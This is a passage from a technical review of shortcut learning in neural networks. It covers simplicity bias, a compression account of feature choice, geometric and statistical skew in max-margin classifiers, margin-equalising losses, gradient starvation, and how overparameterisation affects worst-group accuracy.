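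The notions also differ on when the preference appears. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as existing "even before training", whereas Nakkiran and colleagues describe a sequence that happens during training.

### Architecture or gradient descent?

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the preference to the dynamics of SGD, which finds a simple classifier early and then mostly keeps it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues trace it to the architecture. They point out that networks trained without gradients can also generalise well, and that untrained networks already compute simple functions. The components that favour simplicity include ReLUs, residual connections and *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activity in each layer. Adding units to a layer doesn't affect the preference.

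They also tested whether an untrained network's preference persists after training. On a modular arithmetic task where the right answer keeps switching as the inputs grow, a ReLU network could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones when the answer switched quickly. Some networks with other units learned even the hardest version once the researchers scaled the units' inputs appropriately.

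A similar experiment involved a shortcut. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the intensity of the colour indicated the number the network had to predict. Networks with a small scaling factor, which makes an untrained network's function simple, learned the colour more easily. Networks did best on the digit with an intermediate factor and got worse again with a large one. The researchers changed neither the data nor the training method, so the architecture must have affected which cue the networks used.

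Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further and used an algorithm to search for new units suited to each task. One task used collages of handwritten digits and photographs, like those of Shah and colleagues. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than guessing when only the photograph was informative. With units chosen to favour the photograph, the same network used the photograph much more.

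This success has two limits. The search needed validation images in which only the photograph indicated the label, so someone already had to know which feature the network should use. And after long enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. Gradient descent therefore still matters even when the architecture initially favours the more complex feature, which is consistent with the 2024 paper's statement that its results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of gradient descent.

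The cause of the preference affects which remedies are plausible. If it came only from gradient descent, a better training method might remove it, but these experiments suggest that a designer can also change it by choosing different components.

### Why researchers credit simplicity with generalisation

Mingard and colleagues' experiments with small functions show why a network needs some preference of this kind. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, but nearly all of them predict the remaining inputs poorly, so a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing.

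To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible for the networks' success, the researchers weakened it by spreading the random starting weights of a tanh network more widely. The network with the weaker preference made many more errors when the true function was simple. It was still strongly biased toward simplicity, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the enormous number of complex functions. When the true function was very complex, both networks did badly.

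Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also fell as the starting weights became more spread out. This fits the pattern in the small functions, but it is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not calculate the probabilities for such large problems and the spread of the weights may affect training in other ways.

The tests in these experiments are i.i.d. tests, since the same function determines the answers for the training and test inputs. In terms of Geirhos and colleagues' taxonomy, a preference for simplicity helps a network get from rules that fit the training data to rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, because it helps the network avoid rules that only memorise the training examples. Among the rules that remain, the network favours the simplest, so the preference helps it reach the rule its designers intended only if that rule is also simple.

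Even on i.i.d. tests, the usual degree of simplicity is not always best. When Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions in 2025, they gained almost nothing on standard image classification and rediscovered a smooth version of the ReLU that many networks already use. But on 16 tabular datasets, the new functions let neural networks catch up with decision trees, which often do better on such data. In a table, a small change such as a different day of the week can change the right answer abruptly, while similar images usually have the same label. Simple functions still worked best on some of the tables, and much more complex ones on others.

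*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that Occam's razor is sensible in general, but that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. The paper therefore uses a small network, which can learn only simple rules, to detect shortcuts in a dataset. This should work for a cue like colour, but it assumes that shortcuts are simpler than the intended rule.

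### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe when that assumption fails. They treat learning as sending labels in as few bits as possible. Suppose two people have the same images, and one wants to send the other the labels. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only the corrections the rule needs. A more accurate rule needs fewer corrections but may take longer to describe.

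For a rule p and N training examples, the expected cost is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits the rule needs per label, compared with the best possible predictions. The idealised learner chooses the rule with the lowest total, L(p) + N·D(p), where N is the number of examples. The description counts once and the extra bits count for every example, so the best choice depends on N.

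In an invented example of a bird classifier, a shortcut based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.35 extra bits per label. The core rule, based on the bird, takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per label. A third rule also uses complicated traces of where each photograph was taken, such as the quirks of particular cameras. It takes 5,000 bits to describe but needs no extra bits per label, because it predicts the labels as well as anything could.

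| Training examples | Shortcut: 100 + 0.35N | Core rule: 1,000 + 0.05N | Rule with complex cues: 5,000 + 0N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **450** | 1,050 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | **1,500** | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 35,100 | 6,000 | **5,000** |

The shortcut and the core rule cost the same when the core rule's longer description has just paid for itself:

N = (1,000 − 100) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 3,000

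The core rule and the complex rule cost the same at

N = (5,000 − 1,000) / (0.05 − 0) = 80,000

With fewer than 3,000 examples, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to the shortcut. Between 3,000 and 80,000, the same preference favors the core rule and protects the learner from relying on the camera traces, which would stop working with photographs from new places. Above 80,000 examples, the preference no longer protects the learner from them.

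Such a window need not exist. If the complex rule took only 1,100 bits to describe, the core rule would never give the shortest total description. With more data, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex rule, which is also unreliable, at about 2,900 examples.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The images came from two "environments", which stand for different sources of data, such as two hospitals. In one environment, red digits had the label "5 or more" and green digits the label "less than 5". In the other, the colours were reversed.

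The first experiment tested colour as a simple shortcut. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit always did. With little training data the network relied on colour, but with more it switched to the digit.

The second experiment tested a complex rule. Half the images came from each environment, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so a perfect digit recogniser would be right only 85% of the time. They then added a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels, along the right edge of each image. Each environment had its own 50 patterns. A network that had memorised which patterns belonged to which environment could combine the watermark with the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

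As the amount of training data increased, the network first relied more on the digit, then less as it learned to use the watermarks. The new rule would score higher on an i.i.d. test because it predicts labels better in the same two environments, but it would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a network from unreliable cues. This would be hard to use as a remedy, because someone would have to know how much data is too much, and i.i.d. scores would not show it.

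The researchers also varied the strength and complexity of the cues. When colour was less reliable, the network stopped using it with less data. When there were more watermark patterns to memorise, the network needed more data before it stopped using the digit. The training-set sizes at which the network switched correlated at 0.976 with those the theory predicted. The network switched gradually, though, whereas the idealised learner switches all at once.

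Because the researchers could not count the bits in a rule directly, they estimated its description length by training networks on images in which only one feature was informative. They used larger and larger training sets and added up the extra loss before the networks had fully learned the feature. A feature is therefore "simple" if a network can learn it from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it uses when several compete, but this doesn't mean the network is compressing anything. The result also comes from only one type of small network, because the estimates require training so many networks from scratch.

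Complex cues of this kind probably exist in real data. Liu and He's networks got better at identifying which dataset an image came from as their training sets grew, so at least some of the cues that distinguish datasets take a lot of data to learn. If such cues correlated with the label, a larger training set might increase a network's reliance on them. A small network like those proposed for detecting shortcuts could easily miss them.

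### When training time runs out

The compression account has no term for training time, and Paren's work on parities shows why it may need one. In one experiment, a small transformer had to learn an 18-bit parity with no competing features and no label errors. Paren either fixed the number of training steps at 10,000 or increased it in proportion to the data.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training / test accuracy | Proportional steps: training / test accuracy |
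|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples. With 2,400 it memorised the training set, and with 80,000 it could not fit the training set. Given ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the 80,000 examples. More data had made the right rule easier to identify but slower to learn. A network can therefore miss the rule that best compresses the data if its training ends too early.

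The parity experiments also include a clear case where the preference helped. The transformer and the fully connected network learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples, only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. They could have memorised those examples, but they found the rule that works for all the others. A parity is complex when measured by frequency, but it was evidently easier for these networks than a rule with thousands of separate exceptions.

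The best strength for this preference depends on the data. Paren used a dataset with five features, in which the more predictive features were harder to extract. A small transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached about 78% accuracy, far above any of the fully connected networks. With much more data, the fully connected networks did better. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, although the networks differed in more than architecture.

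### Low frequencies in textured images

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied simple cues in natural images, including microscope images of tissue and photographs of fabric and the ground. Frequency here is a property of the image, not of the function the network computes. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as shading, and high frequencies are fine detail. A network could use fine detail through a very simple function, so a preference for low frequencies in an image is not the same as spectral bias.

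The researchers removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. On the tissue, fabric and ground images, networks depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. When they trained new networks with these frequencies removed from both the training and test images, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where an object's shape matters more, it rose by only 0.6%.

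The low frequencies had therefore kept the networks from making full use of more informative detail. This resembles the experiment in which Shah and colleagues' networks ignored perfect features in favour of a simpler, less reliable one, but here the images are real. Simplicity may not fully explain the result, though, because low frequencies make up most of the variation in an image, and the researchers rescaled the images after removing them, which made the fine detail more prominent. The gain could come partly from this added prominence, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with amplified features.

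The largest gain, up to 40%, came on images with artificial fog. Fog mainly affects low frequencies, and the researchers removed those after adding the fog, so they also removed much of the fog. The gain therefore overstates how much the networks' rules had improved. On blurred images, which lack fine detail, removing low frequencies sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Results were more mixed for pictures of galaxies and satellite images of land. Without the lowest frequencies, accuracy fell by about 1% on ordinary test images but rose by 3% to 7% on altered ones. The low frequencies in these images carried useful information, but it was less reliable when the images were altered.

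## Why do networks take shortcuts even when the right feature is just as easy?

A network may rely on a spurious feature because that feature adds information the core feature lacks, or because it is simpler or more prominent. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, argue that these explanations leave out a common case. They show that a linear classifier can rely on a spurious feature that sometimes predicts the wrong label, even when a linear boundary on the core feature alone would classify every example correctly.

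Their main example is separating the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They passed each image through a fixed layer of random weights, with enough units for a straight boundary to separate the two classes. They then added one input, either +B or −B, like a background with two possible colours. This input tended to match the label in training but always pointed to the wrong class in the test. The more often it matched the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was in the test.

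To find the cause, they studied only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core feature determines the label.
- The core feature has the same distribution in training and in the test.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is unrelated to the core feature.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
- The two features occupy separate inputs.

Each condition rules out a more obvious reason for failure. For example, many weak cues could together predict every label, so these tasks allow only one cue with two values.

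### When the best boundary ignores the shortcut

The simplest task of this kind should be harmless because the core feature always equals the label y, which is 1 or −1. The spurious feature is yB for the majority of examples and −yB for the minority. This gives only four kinds of example, much like the four groups in Waterbirds. The classifier's score is the core feature times a weight w_c plus the spurious feature times a weight w_s.

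A max-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible. An equivalent description is that it has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. This classifier matters because Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches it, given unlimited time, whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes. Here the requirements are:

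majority: w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1

minority: w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1

Adding the two lines shows that w_c must be at least 1. The smallest solution is therefore w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, which ignores the spurious feature. This holds no matter how rare the minority is, as long as it contains at least one example. The four-point task has a spurious correlation but doesn't reproduce the failure on digits, so something else must cause that failure.

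### Geometric skew

In the four-point task, every example is equally easy to classify by the core feature. Real examples vary in difficulty, and a small group is less likely than a large one to contain very hard examples.

Suppose the spurious feature is 1 or −1. The hardest majority examples have a core feature of strength 1, and the hardest minority examples have one of strength 2. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give the hardest majority examples a score of 1. But a weight of 2/3 on the core feature and 1/3 on the spurious one also works:

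majority: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 = 1

minority: 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 = 1

The *norm*, or overall size, of these weights is √(4/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.75 instead of 1. These weights give the max-margin classifier for these examples, which uses the spurious feature even though the core feature alone classifies every example correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. As they added training examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10, a max-margin classifier needed larger weights to fit them. They don't prove why, but suspect that bigger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. Because fewer examples take smaller weights to fit, a classifier can use the spurious feature for most of the majority's score and needs only small weights on the core features to fit the minority. They call the gap between the size of the weights needed to fit the minority and the size needed to fit all the examples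 a *geometric skew*.

Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority by core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit everyone that way. For B = 1, their theorem bounds the spurious weight in the max-margin classifier:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a majority example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 in training would be misclassified. If r is 0.9, the spurious weight is at most about 0.11. The full theorem has correction terms, and Nagarajan and colleagues offer the bounds as a rough guide to the skew's effect.

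The theorem covers linear classifiers, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to deep networks. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour matched the class. Its accuracy fell by at least 10% when the colour no longer matched.

Another example used photographs of cats and dogs. Most training images had a blue tint and a few had a green one, but the tint was unrelated to the label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test image was green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A dataset can therefore contain a harmful correlation that comparing labels with tints would not reveal.

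### Statistical skew

Training would converge to the max-margin classifier if it ran forever. On the four-point task, that classifier ignores the spurious feature, but the classifier that Nagarajan and colleagues trained for a finite time kept relying on the feature.

Suppose B = 1 and the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time. At the start, all examples have the same loss. The first update raises the core weight by 1 unit and the spurious weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units. The majority examples then reach high scores sooner, so their influence on later updates shrinks. With the exponential loss, e^(−score), the two groups' effects on the spurious weight balance when

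0.9 × e^(−w_s) = 0.1 × e^(w_s), which gives w_s = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10

The spurious weight settles at this value while the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time t. Gradient descent therefore never removes the spurious weight here, but the weight matters less as the core weight grows. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls roughly as 1/ln t, so halving it requires about the square of the training time, such as a million steps instead of a thousand.

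Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause *statistical skew*. Their second theorem gives the same slow rate for any task that meets the five conditions and has no geometric skew. The remaining reliance is greater when the correlation is stronger and disappears when there is none.

One experiment tested for this effect in neural networks by comparing two training datasets. The first contained two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. The second repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example doesn't change which boundary has the largest margin, so any difference in the results must come from the course of training. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature when trained on the second dataset.

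Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent don't rely on the spurious feature in these tasks when both skews are absent. The two skews probably account for all the failures in this narrow setting.

### A perfect feature that a linear model barely uses

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a linear task in which the failure is much more severe. Each example has the form

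x = [B·z, y, noise]

The first of the 300 inputs is the shortcut z multiplied by B = 10. The shortcut matches the label y 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The second input is y itself, so a classifier could copy it and never make a mistake. The other 298 inputs are random noise.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all of them correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The shortcut matched the label in 10% of the test examples, and the model classified about 90% of these correctly. It classified only about 30% of the rest correctly, which Puli and colleagues call the *leftover group*, so its overall test accuracy was about 36% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%).

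A weight of 1 on the label gives every example a score of 1. The shortcut input is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same score to the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right. The other 10% get a score of −1, and the model corrects them by memorising their noise.

Suppose we add a leftover example's own noise values, multiplied by its label, to the model's weights. That example's score rises by about 298 units, one for each noise input. Any other example's score changes by a random amount, typically only about √298 ≈ 17 units in either direction. The benefit grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the disturbance to other examples grows only as its square root. The model can therefore fit the leftover examples without getting others wrong, provided there are few leftover examples compared with the number of inputs. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples,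 so the shortcut determines most of the answers.

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the label input when the leftover group is small enough and B and the number of inputs are large enough. The classifier then does no better than guessing on new leftover examples. The theorem requires the leftover group to be less than a tenth of the training data. The experiment is right at that limit, so it illustrates the theorem, but the theorem may not cover it.

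This linear model fails with only 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. Researchers often attribute shortcuts to *overparameterisation*, the use of models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data, but this model is not overparameterised. A corollary shows that the failure can occur whenever the number of inputs is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, if the leftover group is small enough.

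Both features in this task need only a straight boundary, so simplicity can't explain why the network relies on the shortcut. The shortcut is still easier in one respect because it is ten times larger in the input, which Hermann and colleagues would call amplification. Its prominence could explain the result.

### Making the margins equal

A classifier that copies the label gives every example the same margin, but one that uses the shortcut gives the majority larger margins unless it uses noise to make up the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if training favoured equal margins over large ones.

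Their second theorem shows that equal margins remove the shortcut in the linear task. If every training example must have exactly the same margin, 1,000 examples impose 1,000 equations on 300 weights. Using only the feature that matches the label satisfies all of them, and with random noise there is almost certainly no other solution, so the classifier ignores both the shortcut and the noise.

Ordinary *cross-entropy*, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as scores rise, so it always rewards a larger margin. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that stop rewarding an example once its margin is large enough. One of them adds a penalty on the square of the model's output f(x):

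loss = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neural network trained with losses of this kind reached 100% test accuracy on the task, while the same network trained with cross-entropy did worse than guessing.

They also tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and the label is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The first figure in each cell is for training settings chosen using group labels, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

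| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Logarithmic penalty on large outputs | 78.2% / 77.9% | 82.8% / 74.2% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Squared penalty on outputs | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It depends heavily on group labels to choose its settings, while the penalties still help without those labels.

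These results are encouraging, but each figure averages only two runs. They are weaker evidence about the cause than the linear task is, because a penalty on large outputs may help for several reasons. Puli and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate and the amount of *weight decay*, which keeps weights small, could change ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. They suggest that when both are large, training is too unstable for the margins to grow, which would fit their explanation.

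### Gradient starvation

The squared penalty comes from an earlier paper, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), which explains shortcuts differently. An example contributes less to training once a network classifies it confidently. With cross-entropy, its contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^score), which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5. If a quickly learned feature gives most examples high scores, little of the training signal remains for learning other features.

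Two crescent-shaped groups of points illustrate this. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network learned an almost straight boundary that used only one coordinate and passed very close to the points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

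They formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in an idealised, very wide network when the training examples mix two features of unequal strength. A feature's "strength" here depends on how prominent it is and how well it predicts the label, so the theorem doesn't distinguish availability from predictivity.

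The squared penalty, which they call *spectral decoupling*, removes the link between the features in their equations. They tested it on coloured digits. In training, the colour matched the label 85% of the time on average, while the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time because they had flipped a quarter of the labels. In the test, the colour matched 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

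The penalised network still learned the colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, the ordinary and penalised networks were both right just 9.4% of the time. But only the ordinary network was completely confident in its answers. So when both cues were present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour in the penalised network.

This is useful evidence about the remedy, but it doesn't isolate gradient starvation as the cause, because colour was the better predictor in training and even an ideal learner would have relied on it. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, which they acknowledge is not generally possible.

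On CelebA, their penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. But Puli and colleagues' ordinary network reached 72.8% on the worst group. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore depend on how carefully researchers tune the ordinary network.

### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues explain the effect of prominence with a related idealisation, an extremely wide network. The weights of such a network hardly move during training, and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The *neural tangent kernel* describes these features by giving, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other.

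They calculated how sensitive such a network is to the shortcut and core features in their two-feature dataset. In a network without nonlinear units, the sensitivities are always equal, whatever the amplification of each feature. In a ReLU network, the difference has the same sign as

(α_s μ_s)² − (α_c μ_c)²

Here α is a feature's amplification, and μ grows with its predictivity, so higher amplification can make up for lower predictivity. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, and a core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28. According to the formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

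The formula gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size. It also assumes a two-layer network and examples close to their class averages, and it uses an approximation to the kernel.

The result for linear networks seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model fails badly, but the difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' dataset, the classes overlap and the model has no noise inputs it could use to memorise exceptions. Ordinary linear classification then has a definite best solution, and multiplying an input by 10 divides its weight by 10, which leaves the model unbiased. In Puli and colleagues' task, a straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, so training favours the classifier with the smallest weights, which gives larger inputs an advantage.

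### Larger models and memorised minorities

A model doesn't have to be overparameterised to learn a shortcut, but overparameterisation can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. They gave each group equal total weight in the loss, so that a high error rate on a small group would raise the loss as much as the same error rate on a large one.

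When training gave extra weight to minority groups, the smallest network on CelebA had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but the error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

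A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so it has to learn a rule that works for every group, whereas a large one can use the spurious feature and memorise the examples where it fails. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible.

Sagawa and colleagues' artificial dataset has 3,000 training examples, and the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of them. A model that uses this feature has to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core feature is much noisier. Even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 480. When they balanced the groups or made the spurious feature uninformative, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

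They also proved a version of this for linear models. With enough noise inputs, the squared norm of a classifier grows with the size of the minority if it uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature. If the minority is small enough and the spurious feature is clear enough, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong.

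This also explains why giving the minority more weight may not help a large model. The max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, so reweighting them doesn't change it, but removing majority examples does. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on all the data.

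This explanation is limited to cases where the core feature is noisy. In those cases, as in Hermann and colleagues' two-feature dataset, even an optimal classifier would make some use of the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, showing that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on an i.i.d. test. Nagarajan and colleagues' puzzle concerns a core feature that is always right, so the spurious feature offers no such advantage.

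### When an unbalanced dataset helps

If a network learns a shortcut quickly, the examples it still gets wrong will dominate later training. This could lead it to memorise those examples or to learn the core feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case in which the network learned the core feature.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The shortcut gave the right answer more often in some training sets than in others, and the networks were then tested on 2,048 lists where the shortcut was always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 runs reached 100% accuracy on this test at some point during training.

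| Transformer | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two attention heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one attention head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

A stronger correlation kept most one-layer networks relying on the shortcut, but it made two-layer networks more likely to learn the true rule. The two-layer networks typically learned the shortcut first, then improved on the examples that contradicted it while remaining accurate on the rest.

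Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network uses the shortcut to classify the majority confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further training. At the end of training with a 90% shortcut, the minority contributed about 9 times as much as the majority in one-layer networks with one head, and 17 times as much in two-layer networks with two heads. But the one-layer networks still relied on the shortcut, so a strong signal from the minority is not enough to move a network off it. Chou and Hoang suggest that the second layer provides room to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut.

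The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. Two-layer networks did worst when the largest number gave no information about the label, so the shortcut may also have helped by teaching them to tell odd from even, which they also need for the sum. The benefit of a second layer disappeared in a related task based on remainders after division by three, where a one-layer network did best. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% with the 90% shortcut, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

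In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) focus instead on randomness in training. They treat each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

This game is stable when all the examples choose the core feature, and also when they all choose the shortcut. If the network learns the shortcut first, the core feature can offer a higher payoff when all the examples choose it, but the shortcut is safer when they are divided. Li and colleagues conclude that training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches lets training move towards the core feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance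 on colour, but random noise in the images increased it.

The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and that each example trains mainly one of them. It therefore describes how one part might dominate, but not why a network would develop such parts. The result for small batches resembles Puli and colleagues' finding that large learning rates can help, since small batches and large learning rates both make training less steady.

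### Which explanations compete?

Geometric skew, Puli and colleagues' theorem and Sagawa and colleagues' theorem are compatible. In each, using the shortcut for the majority and handling the exceptions separately takes smaller weights than using the core feature for every example. They differ in how the classifier handles the exceptions. If it uses the core feature for them, as in Nagarajan and colleagues' account, it may still classify new exceptions correctly. In the example with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, reversing the spurious feature lowers a score from 1 to 1/3, which still gives the correct class. Puli and colleagues object to the theorem on geometric skew for this reason, and give a case where a classifier puts weight on the shortcut but is right on every test example. If the classifier instead memorises noise to fit the exceptions, it will fail on new ones.

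With longer training, reliance on the shortcut should slowly decline if it comes from statistical skew, but remain if it is built into the max-margin classifier. Both sources of reliance may contribute to the failure in Puli and colleagues' experiment. The first update there moves the weight on the shortcut input by 10 × 0.8 = 8 units and the weight on the label input by 1. Because the shortcut input is also ten times larger, the shortcut affects the score 80 times as much after this step.

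Gradient starvation and the uniform-margin account compete because they explain the success of the same penalty differently. Puli and colleagues show that the penalty works on their linear task even though the task violates an assumption of the starvation theory. Equal margins are therefore the better explanation for that task. Starvation may still matter in other tasks. In starvation, statistical skew and shortcut saturation, examples lose influence once the network classifies them confidently. The outcome then depends on whether the network learns a general rule from the remaining examples or memorises them.

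Most of these accounts don't require the shortcut to be simpler than the core feature. In Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks and in Puli and colleagues', a straight boundary is enough to classify using either feature. Puli and colleagues also say that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early, and doesn't explain why they fail to learn a better feature later. Networks can therefore take shortcuts without simplicity bias in Shah and colleagues' sense, although a preference for small weights is still a bias of the learner. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is "no one unique mechanism" even in the simplest tasks, and question whether a single remedy could address every cause.

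## Is the harder feature missing from the network, or present and unused?

Most of the theorems about margins and skews concern linear classifiers, which are given their features. A deep network has to learn its features, so if it ignores a bird, it may never have learned to detect the bird, or it may detect the bird but give the background more weight. The experiments in which networks relied on a digit and ignored the vehicle below it measured only the networks' outputs, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

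### Reading a feature from inside a network

All the layers of an image classifier except the last form its *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, called its *representation*. For ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The network *represents* a feature if we can recover the feature from these numbers. It *uses* the feature if the score depends on it.

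Suppose a representation contains only two numbers. One is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the other is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A positive score means "waterbird", and the last layer computes

score = 3 × background + 1 × bird

A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. The network gets every minority image wrong, although its representation contains the correct type of every bird. Weights of 0 on the background and 1 on the bird would classify all the images correctly.

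A *linear probe* tests whether such weights exist. Researchers keep the feature extractor fixed and train a new linear classifier on its output to predict the feature. The probe's training examples must break the spurious correlation, or the probe could learn the background too. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), a max-margin probe also has a simplicity bias.

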